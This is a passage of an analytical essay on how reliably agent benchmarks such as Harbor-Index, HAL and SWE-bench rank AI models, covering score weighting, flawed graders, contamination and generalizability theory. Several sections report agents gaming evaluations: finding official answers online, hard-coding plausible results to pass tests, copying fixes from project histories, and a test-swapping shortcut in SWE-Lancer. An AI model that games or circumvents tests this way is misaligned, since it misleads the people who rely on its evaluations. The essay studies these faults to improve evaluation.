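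If anything, the auditor, Gemini, seems to have been too strict. The researchers compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, on 74 of the tasks. Opus accepted 21, and Gemini accepted 16 of those 21 and none that Opus rejected. With 1,311 tasks to choose from, rejecting some good ones is probably better than accepting bad ones.

Fourteen people with experience in the relevant fields then reviewed the remaining tasks against the same two criteria, and three senior reviewers picked 100 for difficulty, variety and what the failures revealed about the models. Finally, reviewers reread the attempts, looking for incorrect work that had passed and correct work that had failed. They repaired what they could, reran the models and dropped any task that was still broken or had become too easy.

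### What Harbor-Index measures

In the published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex scaffold scored highest, solving 23 of the 82 tasks (28.0%) at a cost of $178. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI solved 11. Each system attempted each task once.

These scores are low partly because the tasks were chosen for being ones that leading models had failed. GPT-5.5's 72% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often it would fail at the work people might give it. The selection may also be unfair to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in the final results that was also used to filter the tasks. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the results are newer versions that were not used in the filter.

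Two grading rules make the index harder. Twelve of the 82 tasks ask the agent to make a program faster, and a solution passes only if it beats the best speed-up so far, so even a large improvement can score zero. The other rule is a time limit, which the researchers typically set at 1.2 times as long as the fastest leading model needed. Across all the systems, 31% of attempts timed out with no answer. The six weaker models timed out about twice as often as the three strongest, so some of the gap between their scores reflects speed. Measuring speed may be fair when a customer is waiting for a reply, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight would care much less about it.

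The filter also changed the coverage, leaving 25 of the 54 benchmarks with no task in the index. Software engineering supplies 31 of the 82 tasks and science 16. The large study included benchmarks in finance, law and medicine, but the index contains no tasks from them. The index is therefore broad in its sources, but little in it resembles the work of a hospital or a bank.

### Depth-first benchmarks, shortened

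HAL includes 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The Harbor study used 100 Verified tasks and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. Harbor-Index keeps five Verified tasks and four Pro tasks.

Each remaining task is as realistic as before, with the same issue, codebase and tests, but fewer tasks provide less evidence. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard has Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning setting on high, in first place at 72% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 68%, a lead of two tasks out of 50. For a system that passes about 70% of the time, the standard error on 50 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On all 500 tasks, the standard error would be about two points.

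A shortened benchmark can also lose variety, even if it keeps the same spread of difficulty. According to EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a guide to running the subset, the subset matches the full set's spread of difficulty but needs only 5 gigabytes of storage, compared with 130. It has a tenth of the tasks but takes up about a twenty-sixth of the space, which suggests that the chosen tasks share more of their software than a random tenth would, and so may come from fewer projects.

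SWE-bench Lite is the official 300-task version of the original benchmark. According to SWE-bench's website, it covers 11 of the original 12 projects and concentrates on more self-contained bug fixes. These tasks are easier to run and grade, but the set has fewer fixes that span many parts of a codebase.

A small set of tasks can preserve the broad ranking of models but still fail to separate two close competitors, and people usually want to know which of those two is better.

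### How many scores become one

A multi-environment battery gives each model a separate score for each environment. Combining these scores into a single number requires deciding how much weight each environment gets, and different weights can change which model ranks first.

Suppose a battery has two environments. Models average 50 in the easier one and 5 in the harder one.

| | Easier environment | Harder environment | Plain mean | Mean after dividing by the averages |
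|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 4 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 48 | 8 | 28 | 1.28 |

Model A scores 60 in the easier environment and 4 in the harder one, while model B scores 48 and 8. Model A wins on the plain mean, 32 to 28. Dividing each score by the environment's average (50 and 5) gives model A 1.2 and 0.8, for a mean of 1.00, and model B 0.96 and 1.6, for a mean of 1.28, so model B wins. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the environments differently. Model A is 12 points ahead in the easier environment and 4 points behind in the harder one, so model B wins whenever a point in the harder environment counts for more than three in the easier one. The plain mean counts points in both environments equally, while dividing by the averages makes one point in the harder environment count for ten in the easier one.

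AgentBench divides each score by the average for that environment, from the table above, and takes the mean of the eight results. Liu and colleagues chose this method because a plain mean would depend heavily on web shopping, where scores were high, and would nearly ignore environments where every model did badly. GPT-4 scored 4.01, about four times as high as the average model.

AgentBench's weighting rule also changes the order of real models. Google's chat-bison-001 had a plain mean of 20.5 across the eight environments, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Instant at 19.7, but Claude Instant leads on the official score by 1.60 to 1.39. Without the 50 lateral thinking puzzles, chat-bison-001 would have led on the official score as well. Claude Instant uncovered 12.6% of the plots in those puzzles, and chat-bison-001 uncovered 4.4%. Because the average score on the puzzles was only 3.5, a point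 there counts for almost nine times as much as a point in web shopping.

Liu and colleagues kept the 2023 averages as permanent weights so that later models' scores would remain comparable with the first ones. The disadvantage of fixed weights grows as models improve. A model with full marks in every environment would score about 10.1, with 35% of that coming from the puzzles and 4% from web shopping. These weights reflect only how difficult each environment was for models in 2023. Few people choosing an agent would give puzzles nearly nine times the weight of shopping, and Liu and colleagues never argued that they should.

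Even a plain mean requires a choice between averaging over environments and averaging over tasks. If AgentBench counted every task equally, the database environment would have 27% of the weight and the card game less than 2%. Harbor-Index does count every task equally, so software engineering makes up 38% of its score. That share depends on which tasks survived the filter, not on a judgment of how much software work matters.

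A statistical model offers a way to estimate the weights from the results. The usual tool is *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a hidden, or latent, ability θ, and that its chance of passing a task is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and sharpness values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has an even chance of passing.

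Suppose the two environments in the example have 100 tasks each. In the simplest version of the method, every task has the same sharpness, so a model's estimated ability depends only on how many tasks it passes. Model A wins by 64 passes to 56, as it did on the plain mean. If sharpness can vary, each pass counts in proportion to the sharpness of its task, and model B wins if the harder tasks are more than three times as sharp as the easier ones. The choice of statistical model may therefore still determine the winner, though less visibly.

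A latent ability estimate has a clear advantage over an average when some results are missing. HAL has no result for Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, and averaging its scores on the other eight benchmarks would overstate its ability if the missing one was hard. Item response theory estimates task difficulty separately from model ability, so it can compare models tested on partly different sets of tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap.

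The drawback is that this approach assumes a single ability lies behind all the results. That may be a fair approximation, since Shi and colleagues found that one shared factor explained most of the variation in their scores, but it works badly for specialized models. A model that is excellent with databases and very poor on the web can get the same estimate as one that is mediocre at both, so a company that needs a database agent couldn't use the estimate to choose between them.

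## What makes a benchmark score wrong?

Averages, weights and latent ability estimates are all calculated from the same table of passes and failures, and all assume that each entry is valid. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two ways an entry can mislead. A benchmark lacks *outcome validity* if its grader passes work that doesn't do the task or fails work that does. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the skill being tested, or can't succeed despite having it. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with outcome validity and seven had problems with task validity. The ten included SWE-bench and WebArena, as well as GAIA and τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), which both supply tasks to HAL.

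### The tasks that o3 kept failing

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its older model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. All 82 had passed the three-person reviews of 2024.

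In 49 of the 82, the tests were too strict. One example is pylint-4551, from a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue because a companion program, which draws diagrams of a codebase, ignored *type hints*, the notes that give the kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, though its name doesn't appear in the issue. If a system repairs the diagrams without a function of that name, the test file won't load and the attempt fails.

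In another 26 tasks, the tests covered things that weren't in the issue. The SymPy task sympy-18199 concerns a function that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), which means finding the numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer zero when a is a multiple of p. But the programmer's pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

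The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, all of which o3 had trouble with. That is 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, though the true share may be higher because the other 362 went unreviewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* (2026), a news report, wrongly gives 59.4% as the share of all tasks. Choosing tasks by their failures also made it hard to find the opposite fault, a test so weak that a wrong fix passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing without a correct fix in 5.2% of Verified tasks. They also note that insufficient tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

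### Remembering the fix

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

GPT-5.2 could have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes without seeing SWE-bench. A model trained to write current Django code will have learned about features added after the version used in the task. A developer would still have this problem after removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

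OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence of contamination in models from three developers: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the programmer's fix and the tests, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the model's next reply. One judge model rated how much new detail about the task each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

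All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini reproduced Django's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix but put it in slightly the wrong place. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and the code beneath it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix for that task deleted those lines, so any agent attempting the task would find them in the files. This is good evidence that Opus had trained on Astropy's code and weaker evidence that it had learned the fix.

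OpenAI published these transcripts without a count of how many tasks each model could recall. The probe therefore establishes that solutions had leaked into training, but not how many points the leak added to scores. A model that reproduces a solution after 15 turns of prompting may not use it when given only a bug report.

Exposure to test items in training doesn't always raise a score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts, appeared in the model's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and the two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. A bug is much harder to rewrite this way because it comes with a whole codebase and a set of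 tests.

### SWE-bench Pro fails its own audit

When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

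For this audit, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents, which could inspect the codebase and run tests, then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

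Some tests were too strict, and some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced. Shi and colleagues found a Pro task with both problems while building Harbor-Index. Its tests look for particular labels in a web page's code and particular wording in log messages, neither of which appears in the instructions. Other Pro tasks had misleading instructions, and some had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which can raise scores where overly strict tests lower them. The engineers considered such lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%.

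Scale Labs, which built SWE-bench Pro, had tried to prevent much of this by writing out the requirements and having people check the tests for relevance. The reviewers evidently missed a great deal, although the benchmark's resistance to contamination seems to have held up somewhat better.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder had suggested in February that contaminated benchmarks could make OpenAI's rivals look better, and the same suspicion applies to Pro. In June, Anthropic listed Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% on Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. But a separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also found fault with the benchmark, judging 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The post's author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps partly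 because it counts only unsolvable tasks, and a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

### Scores above the ceiling

Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but the maximum would be 83.6% if all 82 flawed tasks were impossible. Its score equals about 478 tasks, so even if it solved all 418 of the others, it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, which requires passing at least 57 of them. GPT-5.2 had already cast doubt on the 83.6% maximum during the audit by passing 31 "almost impossible" tasks.

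Some reported scores on Pro are also higher than its faulty tasks seem to allow. Excluding tasks whose main fault was weak tests, the engineers judged about 25% of the benchmark faulty, and the agents 23%. If correct work failed on all of those tasks, the best possible score would be around 75% to 77%, but the reported scores for several Claude models are about 80%.

Recall is the most worrying explanation. A model that has seen `get_annotation` in Pylint's later code can supply the name without any hint from the issue. Anthropic checked for recall in its model Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified. An AI auditor compared every attempt with the programmer's fix and estimated the chance that the model had memorised the fix. It looked for signs such as identical comments and discounted similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every task on which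 any of the models compared seemed to have relied on memory, and recalculated the scores.

Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13 points on Verified. The main setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of them. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, but acknowledges that as the suspect tasks return to the set, the older models' scores fall while Mythos Preview's stays level. One would expect this pattern if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder suspect tasks.

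This is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at repairing software than Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence of how a model passes a task with an unreasonable test. An agent might remember only that a function needs a certain name and work out everything else. Its code would look quite different from the programmer's, and the auditor could easily give it a low memorisation score.

A strong model might also guess the missing requirement. Programmers tend to name things predictably, and `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation. In the SymPy task, an agent that tests the function thoroughly could discover the other two bugs and fix them without being asked. The extra fixes help on the benchmark, but a user who asked for one small change might not want them.

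Many of the 82 tasks may have been solvable. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model that did not consistently solve a task in 64 runs may still have solved it sometimes. Reviewers can also be too harsh. In the Pro audit, the agents that could explore the codebase judged fewer tasks to be flawed than the engineers did, and OpenAI notes that nearby code can often resolve an apparent ambiguity.

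The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributes, and their contributions may differ from task to task. Tasks with the same kinds of fault but drawn from unpublished code would help separate the explanations, because a model could still guess a name but couldn't remember it. Until someone runs such a test, a score of 95% is poor evidence that a model can fix 95% of comparable bugs from their descriptions, though it doesn't prove cheating.

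### An agent that does nothing

Faulty graders are just as common outside software repair. Some of τ-bench's customer service tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never replies would pass, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out. It would pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% recorded for an agent built on GPT-4o. In a few other tasks, the grader searches the reply for certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by sending the customer the entire database.

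WebArena's original graders had milder versions of both faults. When they searched an answer for certain words, they ignored the rest of it, and the language model that judged impossible requests accepted a blank reply. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

Grading errors can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, a computer-use test, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because live websites had changed their layout or addresses. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the test by 28 points. A depth-first benchmark such as WebArena can host its own sites, but someone who adds many web tasks to a battery may have to use the live web.

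The more benchmarks a battery averages, the less an error in one of them changes the overall score. A 38-point error in TAU-bench Airline would move the average of all nine HAL benchmarks by about four points, which is enough to reorder close competitors. The same error would make the whole comparison unreliable for someone who only wanted to compare customer service agents.

### Looking up the answer

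Contamination happens during training, but an agent with internet access can also find the answer during a test. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's records and found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer to a task in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. Some agents found the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and others found the answers in a research paper. On two of the scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to get past the tests.

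Eight cases among thousands of attempts would barely affect a score. They matter because an ordinary pass rate doesn't show them, and a more capable agent may be better at finding answers. Blocking the internet would defeat the purpose of a web research task. It is a more reasonable precaution for software repair, but even an offline codebase can contain the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

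Zhu and colleagues found a more drastic shortcut in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. An agent needed the password to read the tests but not to replace them, so it could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The agent did not have to look for the leaked test examples in HAL's customer service test, because the benchmark's official code included them in the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs. They also found obstacles unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed attempts they examined on three benchmarks.

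### Why hard tasks are often broken

The reviewers who chose the tasks for Harbor-Index rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken, across more than 30 benchmarks, even though Harbor's automated audit had already removed most of the faulty ones. One rejected task, from CRustBench, requires the agent to translate a C program into Rust. The tests accept only one fixed way of connecting the new program to other code, so a correct and safe translation with a different layout fails.

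Harbor's own conversion broke some of the other tasks. All four tasks from the assistant benchmark GAIA2 that reached the reviewers depended on simulated events that the adapter never triggered, so every attempt ran out of time.

This doesn't mean that a third of all the tasks in Harbor's 54 benchmarks are broken. Selecting for difficulty concentrates the faults. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks reject all correct work, and a model solves a share p of the sound ones. The share of its failures that come from faulty tasks is

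f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and models always fail them, those tasks cause about 10% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound tasks, and about 51% of the failures of a model that solves 95% of them. As models improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures even if the benchmark stays the same, so the remaining failures are a weaker measure of what the models can't do.

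A benchmark can therefore become saturated well before the top score reaches 100%. SWE-bench Verified may have been saturating when scores stalled near 80%, although the later jump to 95% shows that saturation is hard to detect from scores alone.

### One large target or many small ones

Developers have an incentive to optimize for a famous depth-first benchmark because they advertise their scores on it. Its tasks are public, and practice on similar tasks directly helps a model's score, whether or not anyone intends to train on the answers. When the benchmark saturates, its score has no other component that could separate the models.

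A battery made of existing benchmarks has the same problems they do, though each problem affects a smaller part of the results. For example, HAL and Harbor both include SWE-bench tasks that models may remember. One advantage of a battery is that its benchmarks don't all saturate at once. The best models already score above 90% on 13 of Harbor's 54 benchmarks, but the other 41 can still show larger differences between models. One of the 13 is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic plans to stop reporting.

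The greater weakness of a battery is that it has so many graders to check. OpenAI's audit of Verified took at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks, and the audit of Pro took 1,430 for 286. At five reviews per task, the 6,627 tasks in the large Harbor study would need more than 33,000. Shi and colleagues relied on an AI auditor for most of the work and gave each surviving task one senior or two junior reviews before the final rounds. That is careful by the field's standards, but OpenAI gave each suspect SWE-bench task much more attention.

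Averaging scores across benchmarks won't necessarily remove their errors. If some graders are too strict and others too lenient, their effects partly cancel. But a model that has memorised many public tasks, or that is good at guessing what a hidden test checks, could gain an advantage on dozens of benchmarks.

Defenders of depth can also point out that SWE-bench's faults are well known because so many people have studied it. OpenAI could compare dozens of attempts at the same task, and outsiders could check its conclusions. A small benchmark in a battery may have no known faults only because nobody has looked for them, so the number of known faults is a bad way to choose between benchmarks.

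Audits are becoming easier to run, which helps batteries most. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect tests and attempts in a depth that used to be impractical at this scale. Its agents reached a similar overall conclusion about Pro to the engineers', but they blamed weak tests less than half as often. This gap is worrying because weak tests let wrong solutions pass, leaving no failed attempt to prompt a closer look. People still need to make the final judgment, but they can spend their time on fewer tasks.

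In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust unless it publishes an audit trail. The trail would include any unstated requirements in the tests, the results of checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. For SWE-bench Verified, a second score on the 418 tasks OpenAI didn't fault would show how much of the reported 95% depends on the 82 tasks it did fault.

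## Does breadth give a more reliable ranking than more tasks?

A benchmark's ranking might change if its builders had picked different tasks or a different kind of work, even if every grader worked perfectly. A developer with a budget for 300 tasks could put them all in one domain or spread them over ten. The more reliable choice depends on what makes rankings change, and *generalizability theory* is a way to measure that. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on testing people, and researchers now apply it to AI.

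### Lasting differences and local advantages

In an essay exam, a student's mark depends on how well they know the subject, whether the questions suit them, and who marks the paper. A marker who is equally strict with everyone lowers every mark without changing the students' order, while one who is strict only about spelling does change it. Researchers use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and then to predict how much the order would change with new questions and markers.

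With agents, models take the place of students, and the benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds are the conditions that could have been different. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define the reliability of a ranking as:

reliability = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + error)

Both quantities are variances, or average squared distances from the mean. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same under any new conditions of the same kind, while 0 means it reflects only the conditions of that test.

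Error in the ranking comes from *interactions*, which are advantages that a model has only under some conditions. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds no error, because it doesn't affect the order. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same rule to an average over six benchmarks, counting a model's special strength on one of them as error because it makes the model's rank change from one benchmark to another.

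With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and n tasks in total, the full formula is

reliability = M / (M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(b × s) + MT/n + R/(n × s))

where M is the variance of the lasting differences and the other capitals stand for these variances:

| Variance | What it covers | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| MB, model by benchmark | A model is better at one benchmark's kind of work than at others | More benchmarks |
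| MS, model by scaffold | A model works better in one scaffold than in others | More scaffolds |
| MBS, all three | A model and a scaffold suit each other on one benchmark only | More of either |
| MT, model by task | A model happens to know the library that one task uses | More tasks |
| R, residual | Luck, and anything else specific to one attempt | More tasks or scaffolds |

Adding tasks to a benchmark raises only n, so it shrinks only the last two terms. A thousand more website tasks would measure very precisely how good each model is with websites, but would add no evidence about whether the same models lead in software repair.

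### An example with invented variances

Suppose, as a made-up example, that M, MB and MT are each 1, MS is 0.2 and MBS is zero. R is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, which is the randomness the statistical model assigns to a single pass or fail. The units are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. If one model passes half the time, a model one unit above it passes about 73% of the time.

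With one scaffold, the formula gives:

| Design | Benchmark error | Scaffold error | Task error and luck | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, 300 tasks | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| One benchmark, unlimited tasks | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ten benchmarks, 30 tasks each | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.76 |

With 300 tasks, luck and the choice of tasks contribute almost nothing to the error, so adding more tasks would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 300 tasks over ten benchmarks cuts the largest source of error to a tenth. If abilities follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.45 means the test orders about 73% of model pairs correctly, and 0.76 means about 84%.

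Breadth also has a limit, because adding benchmarks doesn't reduce the scaffold error. With only one scaffold, that error stays at 0.2 and reliability can't go above 0.83.

By the same formula, ten benchmarks with one task each would reach 0.58, higher than 300 tasks from one benchmark. The formula's assumptions explain why this would still be a bad way to choose a model.

The calculation treats benchmarks as random draws from one large family, all equally informative. A new benchmark with broken graders would count as much as a good one, and two near-copies of SWE-bench would count as two separate kinds of work. The calculation also assumes that every model takes the same tests and that each benchmark has the same number of tasks, and it ignores the time and money needed to set up a benchmark. Hardy and colleagues state most of these limits and warn that adding an arbitrary benchmark may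 help less than adding tasks.

Better sampling can't remove an advantage that a model has on every benchmark, such as having memorised the tasks. That advantage counts as a lasting difference between models, so a ranking can be reliable but wrong.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data show

HAL's results are much less tidy than this example. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 rollouts from its nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, so the researchers used a Bayesian method, which gives cautious estimates where data are missing and a range of plausible values for each variance.

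Squaring their average estimates gives about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for MB, 0.30 for MBS, 0.13 for MS and 0.77 for MT. The benchmark-related error (MB plus MBS, or 0.57) is therefore nearly as large as the lasting differences between models (M). With one scaffold and 300 tasks, these values give a reliability of 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. The paper's own projections, which account for the full range of plausible values, are 0.44 and 0.75 at an equal task budget.

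The size of the gain from breadth is uncertain because the standard deviation of the model-by-benchmark effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.80, which puts its variance, MB, between about 0.01 and 0.64. Near the bottom of that range, one benchmark would do much better than 0.44 and breadth would add less.

The researchers also asked how well each benchmark ranks models at its own kind of work, and how much unlimited tasks of the same type would help:

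| Benchmark | Tasks now | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

TAU-bench Airline would gain the most of the nine benchmarks, at just under 0.10. The paper bases its main claim, that more tasks won't always fix a leaderboard, on these results. Each row covers a single benchmark, so the results don't compare breadth with depth, and the remaining error comes from having tried only two or three scaffolds. The case for more benchmarks rests on the pooled figures of 0.44 and 0.75.

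HAL's nine benchmarks also rank models in quite different orders, whereas the orders would be much the same if one general ability decided everything. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the 36 pairings of HAL's benchmarks, τ averages only about 0.22, so two benchmarks put roughly 61% of model pairs in the same order on average. For SWE-bench Verified Mini and TAU-bench Airline, τ is 0.02, so a model's rank in software repair is almost no help in predicting its rank in airline customer service. Some of this disagreement is noise, since several of the benchmarks are small and scaffolds often differed between benchmarks.

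### Saving money by running fewer tasks

If extra tasks add little, a battery can drop many of them. The full HAL battery costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71. Staying close to the full battery's reliability would cost about $19,000.

The stability of HAL's ranking was tested by drawing random subsets of its tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but models moved by about four places on average, and a different model came first in one draw out of six. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the average move fell to 2.4 places and the leader changed in only 1% of draws, while the saving from running fewer tasks fell to 63%. A laboratory could use the smaller set to track general progress, but it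 would be a poor way to identify the best model.

### Predicting other benchmarks

A reliable general ranking should also predict results on benchmarks outside the battery. Hardy and colleagues compared HAL with four such benchmarks: BFCL v4 (which tests the use of software functions), Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full SWE-bench Verified, and τ²-bench (a larger customer service test). For each of the last two, they first removed the related benchmark from HAL. They then ranked the models both by mean HAL score and by the statistical estimate of each model's lasting ability.

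The estimate agreed better than the plain mean with all four outside benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.789 compared with 0.463. That corresponds to ranking about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside benchmarks, compared with 73% for the plain mean. But SWE-bench Verified had only 20 models in common with HAL, and the other three had six or seven. The intervals are wide, and the researchers could not rule out on any single benchmark that the two methods do equally well.

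They present this as support for diverse tasks, but both rankings use the same diverse battery. The rankings differ in how they combine the scores, since only the estimate allows for missing results. The result is therefore better evidence for adjusting scores than for breadth. A direct test of breadth would compare the nine-benchmark ranking with a ranking from each benchmark alone.

Reliability also depends on which benchmarks are included, not just how many. CORE-Bench Hard separates models better than any of the others. Without it, the signal was less than twice the noise, which corresponds to a reliability below about 0.67. HAL's team has since declared that benchmark solved, so for the newest models the battery may already be less reliable than these figures imply, even though it still has nine benchmarks.

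### One ability behind 54 benchmarks

The Harbor study's results seem to differ. In Shi and colleagues' table of 16 systems and 54 benchmarks, a single factor explained 67% of the variation in scores, or 74% when every model ran in the same scaffold. Systems that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on most of them.

If so, many of the benchmarks are redundant. To find out how many, the researchers started with the benchmark least correlated with the rest and kept adding whichever was least correlated with those already chosen. After they had chosen 12, each of the remaining 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified would have been added next, and it only just met that threshold for redundancy.

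Some of the 12 may have been chosen because they are noisy, since a very short test correlates poorly with other tests whatever it measures. CodePDE, the first one chosen, has five tasks, SLDBench has eight and CyberGym has ten.

Tasks within a benchmark overlap as well. On average, three well-chosen tasks ranked the 16 systems almost the same way the whole benchmark did, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. The correlation ranged from 0.99 on WideSearch, where the tasks are alike, to 0.75 on CyberGym, where they vary. However, the researchers picked the tasks whose results best matched the final scores, and someone building a short test for new models wouldn't have those results.

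Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, studied the more realistic problem of choosing tasks before running the agent. One of their methods sorts tasks into categories, for example by project and length, and takes one from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks chosen this way gave a pass rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This is one favourable example, but the method also had the smallest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks they tried.

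A different subset works better for finding failures. When a language model picked the 100 tasks it judged hardest, 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of tasks picked at random. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer the harder set, even though it would badly underestimate the model's overall score.

Much of what agent benchmarks measure isn't specific to agents. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from about 100 ordinary test questions, such as short coding problems and logic puzzles. Across 14 models, the predictions were off by less than four points on average and put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. They cost under 1% as much as running the agents. The researchers chose the questions separately for each agent benchmark, so this doesn't prove that one ability underlies all four.

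### Do the two findings fit together?

Benchmarks in HAL often disagree, and a single benchmark gives a poor general ranking, whereas most benchmarks in Harbor give similar rankings. These findings can both be true because reliability depends on which models are compared.

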